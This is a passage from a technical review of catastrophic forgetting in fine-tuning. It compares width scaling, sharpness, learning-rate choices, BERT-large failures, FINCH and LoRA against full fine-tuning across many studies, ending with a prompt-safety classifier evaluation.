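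Graldi and colleagues trained small image networks on CIFAR-10, divided into a sequence of tasks, and increased the networks' width under two different scalings. Under the more common one, features move less during training as the network gets wider. In the limit of infinite width they hardly move at all, which is called lazy training and is what Tomihari and Sato assume in their analysis. The second scaling divides the network's output by γ₀√N and multiplies the learning rate by γ₀²N, where N is the width and γ₀ is a constant that sets how much the features move. This keeps their movement roughly the same as the network grows.

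Greater width reduced forgetting under the first scaling but not under the second, where the wider networks had nearly the same results. So width helped only when it made the features move less. Longer training and higher learning rates make the features move more, which would explain why width stopped helping in the third of the earlier studies.

Final accuracy across all the tasks was highest with an intermediate amount of movement, at a γ₀ of about 0.1 at every width. Above that value, forgetting rose sharply. Less movement prevented forgetting but made the new tasks harder to learn. The networks could tolerate more movement when successive tasks were more alike.

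Graldi and colleagues compare relative losses in accuracy, because a network that learned a task better has more accuracy to lose. Their explanation fits the Pythia results, in which the largest model collapsed at a higher learning rate but not at a low one. But their networks were small and weren't pre-trained, so the experiments don't test the benefit that Ramasesh and colleagues found only in pre-trained networks.

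### Damage in the smallest models

Nair and Tao conclude that full fine-tuning harms models with fewer than 300 million weights, because such models have no spare capacity for a new task. Only one of their five models, SmolLM2-135M, is that small, and its results are mixed. Its accuracy on OrcaMath, the source of its training data, fell from 6.0% to 4.8%. On the three other maths tests, its score stayed the same on one, rose 0.3 points on another and fell 0.3 points on the third.

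The drop on OrcaMath may be noise. The model's scores are consistent with a 500-question test, on which it would have answered 24 questions correctly instead of 30.

The 360-million-weight model, SmolLM2-360M, did worse on all four tests after full fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence, but SmolLM2-360M and Gemma-2B may have been tested on a different version of SVAMP, a set of short word problems, from the other three models. Scores on a 300-question test should be whole multiples of 1/300. The SVAMP scores of the other three models all are, but those of these two models are not.

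The training settings are also a weak point. Nair and Tao trained on 10,000 examples and used only one learning rate for each method, 0.00002 for full fine-tuning and 0.0002 for LoRA. In the 135-million-weight model, the training loss levelled off at about 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.74 with LoRA. This gap points to poor optimisation rather than a lack of capacity, because full fine-tuning can reach any solution that LoRA can. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, learned Korean best at a rate 15 times higher than Nair and Tao's rate for full fine-tuning, though that was a very different task.

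The PaLM 2 comparison therefore better supports the idea that small models are more vulnerable. The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA there was 16 points, and the fully fine-tuned model had clearly learned the English task.

### One recipe that helps a small model and harms a larger one

The most direct evidence that size makes full fine-tuning harmful would be a recipe that improves a small model but worsens a larger one from the same family. Only one of the studies here contains a possible example. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) trained two Qwen models to choose from a list of options, using full fine-tuning with a penalty for drifting from the base model's outputs. Before training, the 0.6-billion-weight model scored 56.7% on JevBench, a public set of 231 questions, and the 4-billion-weight model scored 81.4%.

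| Training data | Change at 0.6 billion weights (points) | Change at 4 billion weights (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a customer wants | −3.0 | −6.5 |
| The same, plus reasoning | +2.2 | −4.3 |
| The same, plus reasoning and long documents | +1.3 | −1.3 |

The second and third rows have the right pattern, but the changes are small. In the third row, each model's score changed by three questions. In the second, the small model gained five questions and the large one lost ten. The models also belong to different generations, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, so they differ in more than size.

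Other tests don't show the same reversal. With the third recipe, the small model improved by an average of 1.2 points across seven further classification and reasoning tests, and the large model by 0.3. On a set of general abilities, including maths and instruction following, the large model gained 1.5 points and the small model 0.2. The baseline effect could explain the large model's smaller gain on the classification tests, where it started about 20 points ahead.

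This case isn't sound evidence of a size effect. The mT0 reversal is different because training harmed both of those models. Hwang and colleagues' image classifiers, which include small, base and large vision transformers, also show no steady effect of size.

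## Experiments that vary the learning rate

Several of the failures described so far depend on the learning rate. The largest Pythia model forgot less than the smallest at one rate and more at a higher one, and most of the collapse on ImageNet-RIB disappeared when Hwang and colleagues switched to gentler optimiser settings. Much of the damage may come from steps that are too large for the model. If so, a developer could fix the problem without freezing any weights.

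### Sharpness and the stability threshold

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction of the weights looks like a parabola, L(w) = ½λ(w − w\*)². The number λ is the curvature, and the gradient is λ(w − w\*). A step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore multiplies the distance from the minimum by a fixed factor:

w_new − w\* = (1 − ηλ)(w − w\*).

At η = 0.01, the outcome depends on the curvature as follows.

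| Curvature λ | Factor 1 − ηλ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | The error shrinks by 10% per step |
| 100 | 0 | One step reaches the minimum |
| 200 | −1 | The weight jumps back and forth forever |
| 210 | −1.1 | The error grows by 10% per step, or 117-fold in 50 steps |

Training is stable only while the curvature stays below 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate η of 0.01. A network has different curvatures in different directions but usually one learning rate, so the largest curvature, called the sharpness, sets the limit. A rate of 0.01 therefore works for a model with a sharpness of 100 but makes training unstable for one with a sharpness of 210, even if the second model is better. Halving the rate makes the second model's training stable, but progress in flat directions then takes twice as many steps.

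In a real network the loss is not a parabola, and a step that overshoots may move the weights to a flatter region where training continues normally. The run then ends with a low training loss, but possibly far from the pre-trained weights. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient descent tends to raise the sharpness during training until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. Rofin and colleagues point out that nobody has proved this for language models, whose optimisers use random batches and rescale the step for each weight.

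### Why wider networks usually need smaller steps

The width of a network is the number of features in each layer. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced the maximal-update parametrisation, a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to the width. The rules are meant to let every layer learn as much as possible without its features growing ever larger as the network gets wider.

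A feature in a middle layer is a weighted sum of N features from the layer below, each of size about 1. At the start of training, the weights are random and have a size of about 1/√N, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum also has a size of about 1. Adam then changes each weight by about the learning rate, η, in whichever direction moves the sum to lower the loss, so the changes add up to about ηN instead of cancelling. At a learning rate of 0.0001, one step can change the feature by about 0.1 in a network of width 1,024 and by about 0.8 in one of width 8,192. To keep this change the same as width grows, the learning rate for these layers has to fall in proportion to 1/N.

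This derivation assumes random starting weights, so it gives a reason to expect lower learning rates for wider pre-trained models, but not an exact rule.

Results from protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, provide some support. Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, compared full fine-tuning with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at 4-bit precision to save memory. They report that small models converged at the same learning rate with both methods, while larger models tended to need a learning rate about ten times lower for full fine-tuning than for QLoRA. The pattern is clearest in the ESM-2 family, which they tested in five sizes.

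| ESM-2 size | Full fine-tuning, fluorescence and stability | Full fine-tuning, secondary structure | QLoRA, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 150 and 650 million | 0.00005 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
| 3 billion | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |

Other model families fit this pattern less well. ProtBERT, with 420 million weights, needed the lower rate on all three tasks, while the larger ESM-2 650M needed it on only one. Ankh Base, with 726 million, instead used the higher rate for full fine-tuning on fluorescence.

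Zeisler and colleagues also didn't search for the best rate at each size. They tuned the 150-million-weight ESM-2, then adjusted the rate and batch size for other models where convergence required it, so a tenfold gap may only mean that they changed the rate by factors of ten. The 3-billion-weight ESM-2 is only twice as wide as the 650-million one, so the 1/N rule suggests halving the rate. The results agree with the theory about the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size.

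### Runs of BERT-large that never started learning

BERT-large is the best-known case of a larger model failing under a recipe that worked for a smaller one. The original recipe, from BERT's developers at Google, used three passes over the data. The learning rate rose to 0.00002 over the first tenth of the steps, called warm-up, and then fell to zero. On small datasets, the loss in some BERT-large runs stayed at its starting value. Neither Mosbach and colleagues nor earlier researchers saw this problem in BERT-base.

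Researchers at the time mostly blamed small datasets or forgetting. To test the first explanation, Mosbach and colleagues cut three larger datasets down to 1,000 examples each and ran 25 seeds on each. With three passes over the reduced data, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as on the full data, only one of the 75 runs failed, so the failures came from having too few training steps rather than too few examples.

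To test the second explanation, Mosbach and colleagues put pre-trained layers back into fine-tuned models, starting from the top. Restoring around 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability to predict ordinary text, in both failed and successful runs. The failed runs had lost more of this ability, but they hadn't learned the new task either, so learning the new task can't have displaced it. They conclude that the optimisation failure caused the forgetting.

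They attributed the failed runs to vanishing gradients in the lower layers, while the top layers still received gradients of a reasonable size. By the end of training, gradients in a successful run were nearly 100 times larger than in a failed one.

The original recipe had also left out a part of Adam called bias correction. Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Both averages start at zero, and the correction for this multiplies step t by

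√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

Adam's bias correction multiplies the step size by 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth, and the factor approaches 1 after a few thousand steps. Without the correction, the tenth step is about 6.5 times too large. RTE has 2,491 training examples, so three passes in batches of 16 take only about 470 steps, including 47 of warm-up, and much of the run takes place while the steps are too large.

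Mosbach and colleagues kept the peak learning rate at 0.00002, restored the correction and trained for 20 passes, which also lengthened the warm-up on RTE to about 310 steps. They compared this with the original recipe and with Mixout, an earlier remedy that randomly swaps parts of the network back to their pre-trained state during training. The table gives the mean over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. MRPC tests whether a model can recognise paraphrases, and CoLA tests whether it can judge if a sentence is grammatical.

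| Recipe | RTE (accuracy) | MRPC (F1) | CoLA (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.9 (4.5) | 84.0 (3.9) | 45.6 (25.6) |
| Mixout | 65.3 (7.9) | 87.8 (3.8) | 51.9 (20.9) |
| Bias correction, 20 passes | 67.3 (2.7) | 90.3 (0.8) | 62.1 (1.8) |

On RTE, the average run under the original recipe scored below 53%, the score from always giving the most common answer. The two recipes were much closer in their best runs. On CoLA, the best score was 64.6 with the original recipe and 65.3 with the new one. The new recipe mainly prevented failures, and did less to improve runs that would have worked anyway.

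Adding bias correction alone also made training on RTE more stable, which is good evidence that oversized early steps caused many of the failures. The parabola describes these failures only in part, because the loss did not explode. Instead, the weights moved into a bad valley, separated from the good solution by a barrier, and stayed there. Width also probably doesn't explain the difference between the two versions of BERT, because BERT-large is only a third wider than BERT-base. It has twice as many layers, which seems more relevant when gradients fade on their way to the lower layers, though Mosbach and colleagues did not test this.

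Fine-tuning can still fail at higher learning rates even with bias correction. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, needed failed runs to study, so they raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 for BERT-large and to 0.00003 for RoBERTa-large. Between 9 and 13 of every 20 runs failed, despite bias correction and a warm-up.

### More forgetting at the same training loss

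Recent language models can usually fit their fine-tuning data at a range of learning rates, so it is more useful to measure what else they lose at each rate. Comparing models after the same number of steps would be misleading, because the model trained at the higher rate would also have learned more of the new task. Rofin and colleagues therefore compared models at the same training loss.

They used four models with about one billion weights each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They fine-tuned them on Anthropic-HH, the conversations Springer and colleagues used, and held the learning rate constant after a warm-up of 20 steps. Throughout training, they tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense.

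Every model lost some general ability at every learning rate. At any given training loss, models trained at higher rates had lost more of this ability. On a second instruction dataset, Tülu 3, most of the forgetting happened early and scores then stayed flat.

To see whether the features had changed too, Rofin and colleagues used the mean principal angle. For one layer, they found the k directions in which the base model's features vary most, and did the same for the fine-tuned model. Each set of directions spans a subspace. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to k. The measure is their average,

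MPA = (1/k) Σᵢ arccos σᵢ(Q_base Q_FTᵀ),

where the rows of each Q are one model's k directions and σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product. For example, two planes that meet at 30 degrees share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees and the mean is 15 degrees.

Higher learning rates rotated the features further at equal training loss. Rofin and colleagues also tried CKA but found it too noisy. As a check, they used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's features into many simpler ones. In Gemma 3, the movement of those simpler features tracked the mean principal angle almost perfectly. However, the angle stays at zero if fine-tuning only rearranges features within the same subspace. It also doesn't show whether the features moved unevenly across different kinds of input, so it measures drift in general and not feature distortion specifically.

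### Why larger steps might move features further

Rofin and colleagues then measured the angle and the loss at different distances along individual updates in the first 100 steps. As a step gets longer, the angle grows roughly in proportion, but each further increase in length lowers the loss by less and can eventually raise it. They argue that larger steps therefore produce more rotation for the same reduction in loss.

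The parabola shows how this could work. With a curvature of 100, one step has the following effect.

| Learning rate | Distance moved (share of the initial error) | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.005 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.015 | 150% | 75% |

The second and fourth rows end at the same loss, but the weight moved three times as far in the fourth because it overshot. Without overshooting, the argument fails in one dimension, because six or seven steps at 0.001 reach the same loss as one step at 0.005 and cover the same distance. The extra movement has to come from directions sharp enough for the larger step to overshoot, or from something the parabola leaves out.

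They also reproduced the effect in a toy network that multiplies two lists of weights element by element. The network started with a set of pre-trained features, only some of which the new task needed, and had fewer training examples than input variables, so many solutions fitted the data. Training reached almost zero loss with both small and large learning rates, but large ones erased more of the unneeded features.

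### Learning rate decay and overtraining

In the parabola, only the product of the learning rate and the curvature, ηλ, matters. A sharper base model should therefore respond to fine-tuning as if the learning rate were higher. Rofin and colleagues use this to explain catastrophic overtraining. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, and if sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η, a lower rate allows a sharper model. Cutting the rate from 0.0002 to 0.00002 raises 2/η from 10,000 to 100,000.

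Calculating the sharpness of a billion-weight model exactly takes too much compute, so they added tiny random noise to the weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In a 14-million-weight Pythia model, small enough for the exact calculation, the two measures rose and fell together. They then applied the noise measure to pre-training checkpoints of five language models and found that sharpness rose during pre-training.

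Two of the five models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pre-training, with the rate lowered only at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it began to fall. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each, forgetting and feature rotation jumped at the same point in pre-training. The number of tokens alone can't easily explain this, because SmolLM3 was also training on more tokens while its sharpness was flat.

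The links in this argument differ in how well the evidence supports them:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A higher fine-tuning rate causes more forgetting at equal loss | Intervention in four language models |
| A higher fine-tuning rate rotates features further at equal loss | Intervention in four language models |
| Feature rotation causes forgetting | Correlation |
| A sharper base model forgets more | Correlation across checkpoints, with support from the toy network |
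| Learning rate decay makes the base model sharper | Correlation in time; the one direct test did not show it |

For the direct test in the last row, Rofin and colleagues resumed pre-training SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps. One copy kept a constant learning rate, and the other lowered it to zero over the second half. Sharpness followed similar curves in both copies and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to a different pre-training dataset disturbed it, and they say they can't claim this link is causal.

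Other interventions make the general idea more plausible. Rofin and colleagues cite Kazuki Yano and colleagues, who found that pre-training without any decay improves later fine-tuning, and Ishaan Watts and colleagues, who reduced forgetting by controlling sharpness during pre-training. But decay can't easily be the full explanation, because in the controlled experiments of Springer and colleagues, every model's learning rate decayed to zero, and the models with longer pre-training were still more sensitive. A longer run may spend more steps at low learning rates, so decay could contribute there as well.

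### How far a small learning rate protects general ability

If large steps do the damage, a lower learning rate could prevent it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that this works in most cases. They trained language models on MedCalc, which asks for medical calculations from a patient's notes, and ESCI, which asks how well a product matches a shopper's search. They chose these tasks because open models do badly on them. They measured general ability with tests of instruction following, school maths and programming.

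At a learning rate of 0.000001, the models kept much more of their general ability than at higher rates and usually did about as well on the new task. Lin and colleagues note that many studies reporting severe losses of general ability had used 0.000005 or 0.00002. When the ESCI training data contained only the correct label, with no written reasoning, 0.000005 worked about as well as 0.000001.

They explain both results with bounds on forgetting. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, the loss on old data rises by at most

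k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where λ here stands for the size of each step, not the curvature. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first untouched, so even tiny steps carry no guarantee of zero forgetting. And because this is an upper limit, it doesn't prove that larger steps must do more harm. By their second result, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of tokens per example that the model finds very unlikely. If written reasoning contained 25 such tokens and a bare label only one, the label would allow steps five times as large.

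Lin and colleagues acknowledge that small learning rates didn't prevent every loss of general ability and sometimes led to noticeably lower performance on the new task. One of their comparisons suggests that the loss can still be considerable. After training on MedCalc at a rate of 0.000001, Gemma 3 4B scored an average of 67.3% on the general tests. Averaging its weights with the base model's raised this to 76.4% but lowered its accuracy on MedCalc from 55.9% to 25.7%. The same weight averaging raised Qwen3-4B's general score by only half a point, so that model had probably lost little general ability.

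The learning rate doesn't always matter. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) further trained Falcon3-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on 50 million tokens of maths and biology. Full fine-tuning gave identical results at rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, with large gains on the new material and almost no change on general text and code. The paper deliberately tested rates within the stable region, because training had been worse or had diverged at higher rates and the model had learned too little at lower ones. There was also hardly any forgetting for a smaller rate to prevent.

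### The cost of small steps, and rates that follow the loss

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reply that a fixed small learning rate can make the model much worse at the new task. They picked tasks that the base models had seen little of in pre-training: facts about 200 invented authors, university chemistry, and following instructions in Galician. They ran standard fine-tuning at the rate that did best on the new task, and the small-rate version at the largest rate that kept average forgetting below two points on validation data.

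Each cell below gives the score on the new task, followed by the average change in points on four general tests. The Galician score is how often a judging model rated the answer's Galician at least as good as the base model's, adjusted for ties. FINCH is the method that Prashant and colleagues propose.

| Task and model | Standard | Fixed small rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors, Qwen3-4B | 83.5 / −9.6 | 65.8 / −1.5 | 83.3 / +0.1 |
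| Invented authors, Llama-3-8B | 83.3 / −9.0 | 69.5 / −1.4 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 / −10.9 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 65.0 / −1.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 55.8 / −9.6 | 51.7 / −0.1 | 56.7 / +1.7 |
| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 89.0 / −14.3 | 77.5 / −0.7 | 90.0 / −2.4 |
| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 97.0 / −8.5 | 94.0 / −1.8 | 98.5 / −0.5 |

Both sides agree that small learning rates protect general ability. Summed over the six rows, the fixed small rate removed about 92% of the forgetting. It also lowered scores on the new task by between 3 and almost 18 points. The drop was largest for the invented authors, where the model had to memorise names and facts that it could not have learned before. Medical calculations and product matching may depend more on abilities that the base model already has, which would explain why Lin and colleagues found a much smaller drop.

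The comparison somewhat disadvantages the small learning rate. Prashant and colleagues trained for at most five passes, and a model that takes smaller steps may need more. They also chose the small rate to limit forgetting, so we should expect somewhat worse performance on the new task. A fairer test would train the small-rate models until they matched the others on the new task, then compare how much each had forgotten.

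FINCH sets the learning rate from the current training loss:

η = min(η_base / √(L̄ + ε), η_max),

where L̄ is a running average of the loss and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Leaving aside ε and the cap, a loss of 4 halves the rate relative to a loss of 1, and a loss of 0.25 doubles it. The model takes cautious steps while its predictions are poor and longer ones as it learns, whereas the usual schedule peaks early and then declines.

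The formula comes from a bound on how much one step can raise the loss on old tasks. A small step changes the old predictions by at most a constant times η times the size of the gradient, which is itself at most a constant times √L. Dividing η by √L therefore keeps the bound the same at every step. This argument applies to plain gradient descent, but the experiments use AdamW, which largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, so the bound doesn't directly explain the results.

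After training on the invented authors, Qwen3-4B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, fell by 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 with standard fine-tuning. But under both methods, the model's stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Some of the apparent forgetting under standard fine-tuning may come from the model writing shorter answers rather than losing ability. Its average answer on the instruction-following test shrank from 1,721 characters to 572, which makes it harder to meet instructions about length and format.

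It is unclear how much of FINCH's benefit comes from following the loss. FINCH also starts slowly and speeds up later, and a fixed schedule of the same shape might work as well. Prashant and colleagues did not report that comparison.

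## Comparisons of full fine-tuning with parameter-efficient methods

If a smaller learning rate prevents much of the forgetting, developers may not need to freeze any weights to protect a model. The best-known evidence for freezing weights comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and maths in two ways. Continued pre-training used up to 20 billion tokens of raw Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction fine-tuning made up to 16 passes over a set of questions with answers, which contained 73 million tokens for code or 103 million for maths.

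They searched for the best learning rate for each method and applied LoRA throughout the network at ranks of 16, 64 and 256. They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three older tests of common sense and school science. The LoRA results below are for rank 256, except for one old-task score.

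| Training data | New task, full fine-tuning (%) | New task, LoRA (%) | Old tasks, full fine-tuning (%) | Old tasks, LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Maths, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Maths, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The new-task scores are the best that each method reached, so the two halves of a row don't always describe the same checkpoint.

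On raw text, LoRA learned much more slowly than full fine-tuning. After 20 billion tokens of code, it was about as good as full fine-tuning had been after 4 billion. On instructions, LoRA at rank 256 roughly matched full fine-tuning. It kept 7 to 10 points more of the old abilities after training on code, but less than a point more after maths. The paper's title, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", therefore fits the code results better than the maths ones. Biderman and colleagues suggest that LoRA can offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning for maths.

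On the code instructions, neither weight decay nor dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced forgetting much in full fine-tuning. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. It also kept the model's answers more varied. In 50 attempts at each programming problem, the fully fine-tuned model wrote fewer distinct programs than the base model, and the LoRA model fell in between.

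### One learning rate or a whole curve

Two years later, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reported that full fine-tuning can beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. They trained Llama-2-7B for one pass over the same maths instructions, with four learning rates for each method, and tested checkpoints saved during training. For each method, they drew a trade-off curve through the checkpoints that no other checkpoint of that method beat on both measures. With AdamW, the optimiser used in Llama-2's pre-training, the curve for full fine-tuning lay above LoRA's at every rank they tried. For every LoRA checkpoint, some fully fine-tuned checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They found the same with a GPT-2 model of 123 million weights that they had pre-trained themselves.

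The two studies don't contradict each other. When Liu and colleagues compared the methods, each at the learning rate where it learned the new task best, they also found that LoRA learned less and forgot less. An example with invented numbers shows how both findings can be true.

| Method (invented results) | Learning rate | New task (%) | Old tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 60 | 64 |
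| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 63 | 62 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 65 | 57 |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 56 | 63 |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 59 | 62 |
| LoRA | 0.0005 | 62 | 61 |

Full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00002 scores 63 on the new task and 62 on retention, which beats LoRA's best run (62 and 61) on both measures. The other two LoRA runs score lower on both measures than full fine-tuning at 0.00001. LoRA appears to trade some learning for less forgetting when each method uses its best learning rate for the new task, because full fine-tuning then scores 65 and 57.

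Biderman and colleagues plotted trade-off curves, but each curve followed training over time at a single learning rate. Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates cause more forgetting even at equal training loss, so stopping a high-rate run early is not the same as training at a lower rate.

Which comparison is more useful depends on what the developer wants. A developer who needs the highest possible score on the new task will use the learning rate that achieves it, and at that rate full fine-tuning may well cause more forgetting than parameter-efficient methods. If losing a point or two on the new task is acceptable, full fine-tuning at a lower rate may work better. Finding that rate requires a test of the old abilities, though, and developers don't always know in advance which abilities will matter.

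The challenge rests on narrower evidence than the claim it disputes. The LoRA settings that Liu and colleagues list are all for maths, and Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off on maths instructions. LoRA's clearest advantage was on code, so a full sweep of learning rates on code with a model of this size would be a harder test of the claim.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theory of why the optimiser matters. Suppose that fine-tuning changes one weight matrix by ΔW, and let x be the inputs that this matrix receives when the model reads pre-training text. For small changes, they approximate forgetting by

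½ E‖ΔW x‖²,

the average squared size of the change in the matrix's output. An update does little harm if it barely affects the inputs that the model saw in pre-training. Those inputs look different under different optimisers. AdamW leaves a few large values and many small ones, while Muon, a newer optimiser that makes all directions of an update about equally strong, leaves them more evenly spread. The theory predicts that an optimiser of the same family produces updates that suit the pattern.

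In the GPT-2 experiments, fine-tuning with the same optimiser used in pre-training, whether AdamW or Muon, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. Plain gradient descent caused much more forgetting for the same amount of learning. Liu and colleagues argue that LoRA's two thin matrices can't produce the right kind of update in either case, but their theorem compares only optimisers and does not model LoRA.

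### When LoRA learns as much

Experiments by Thinking Machines help explain why LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning on instructions but not on raw text. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two instruction and reasoning datasets, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate separately in each case. At high ranks, the loss fell just as it did in full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, it matched full fine-tuning at first but then fell more slowly, and the lower the rank, the earlier it slowed. Thinking Machines attributes the slowdown to the adapter, the set of weights LoRA adds, running out of capacity.

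A rough calculation shows how much data an adapter can absorb. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per weight, and a typical dataset contains at most about one bit per token that the model could not already predict. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on all layers has about 0.7 billion weights, so it could store roughly 1.4 billion bits, enough for 1.4 billion tokens. A rank-16 adapter could store enough for about 88 million. Llama-2-7B is similar in size, so the 20 billion tokens of raw code in the Biderman experiments would far exceed the capacity of even the rank-256 adapter, while the 73 million tokens of code instructions would fit easily. The estimate works less well at rank 64, where the adapter should also have had ample room for the instructions but scored only 41.7% on HumanEval after four passes, compared with 49.8% at rank 256.

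How well LoRA works also depends on which layers it is applied to. Hu and colleagues originally applied it only to the attention matrices, and many later studies did the same. Thinking Machines found that attention-only LoRA learned more slowly than LoRA on the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of trainable weights. Applying LoRA to the attention matrices as well brought no further gain.

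LoRA also copes less well with large batches than full fine-tuning does. On a set of 10,000 examples, it fell further behind as the batch size grew. This happened at every rank tested, so a shortage of capacity can't explain it. Thinking Machines suspects the cause is that LoRA trains a product of two matrices, BA, which learns differently from a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so developers can usually avoid the problem.

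In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score for each attempt, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. A score carries much less information than a written answer. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives some 320,000 bits assuming one bit per attempt, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has three million weights.

LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Across 14 models, Thinking Machines estimated that the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, but it has no good explanation for this figure. By one line of reasoning, the ratio should be the network's width divided by 2α, where α is LoRA's scaling constant. For a width of 4,096 and the usual α of 32, that would be 64.

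O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), of the model-hosting company Baseten, found a ratio of about 33 in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. The learning rates they tried were spaced by a factor of about three, so their search could hardly have found a ratio between 10 and 33. Their runs were also short, and Thinking Machines has preliminary evidence that short runs need a higher ratio. The exact value seems to matter little, because using a LoRA rate of 0.001 everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning it each time.

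In the same experiments, full fine-tuning reached a loss equal to or lower than LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of the same improvement. So LoRA can learn almost as much as full fine-tuning from datasets of this size. Neither these comparisons nor the experiments by Thinking Machines measured forgetting, so they don't show whether the two methods do equal damage to the model's other abilities.

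A smaller test by O'Neill and colleagues is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning should use the pre-training optimiser. On all four tasks, models fine-tuned with Muon kept more of their general instruction-following ability than models fine-tuned with AdamW, although the base models, Qwen3 and Llama, were probably pre-trained with a form of Adam. But the test compared only one selected checkpoint per optimiser on each task, and comparing full trade-off curves can reverse such results.

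### A two-point gap that disappeared

The learning rate can also create an apparent advantage for full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two small Ettin models to label chatbot prompts as safe or unsafe. The models have about 400 million weights each and share their pre-training data. One is an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and the other is a decoder, which reads from left to right and can write text. They trained on 29,095 prompts, with 15 seeds for most settings, and averaged accuracy over safe and unsafe prompts.

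The first comparison used a learning rate of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, following the tenfold rule. On the encoder, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, a gap of 2.1 points with a 90% confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.0. Under a criterion set before the experiment, the methods would count as equivalent only if the whole interval lay within two points of zero, so this result was inconclusive.

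Alderete and colleagues then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data and repeated the test with each method's best rate. LoRA now scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The interval for the difference ran from 0.75 points in LoRA's favour to zero, well inside the margin for equivalence.

The best learning rate for each method was a quarter of its original rate, so the tenfold ratio between the two rates was not the problem. Both rates had been too high, and this hurt LoRA more. At five times the original rates, LoRA's validation accuracy dropped to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%. A study that sets both rates somewhat too high will therefore tend to favour full fine-tuning, even if the ratio is right.

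On the decoder, where they did not tune the rates, full fine-tuning led LoRA by about 2.7 points. Training the model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict closed this gap too, raising LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning's by about 1.3. Because the reason came after the verdict, it could only help during training. Training with a sentence of the same length but no content did not help.

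They also tested the models on prompts from other sources. These are the encoder's results at the original learning rates:

| Test | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, synthetic prompts including disguised attacks: accuracy | 63.8 | 69.6 |
| ToxicChat, prompts from real users: accuracy | 79.1 | 82.4 |
| OR-Bench, harmless prompts that look harmful: share wrongly flagged | 37.9 | 27.1 |

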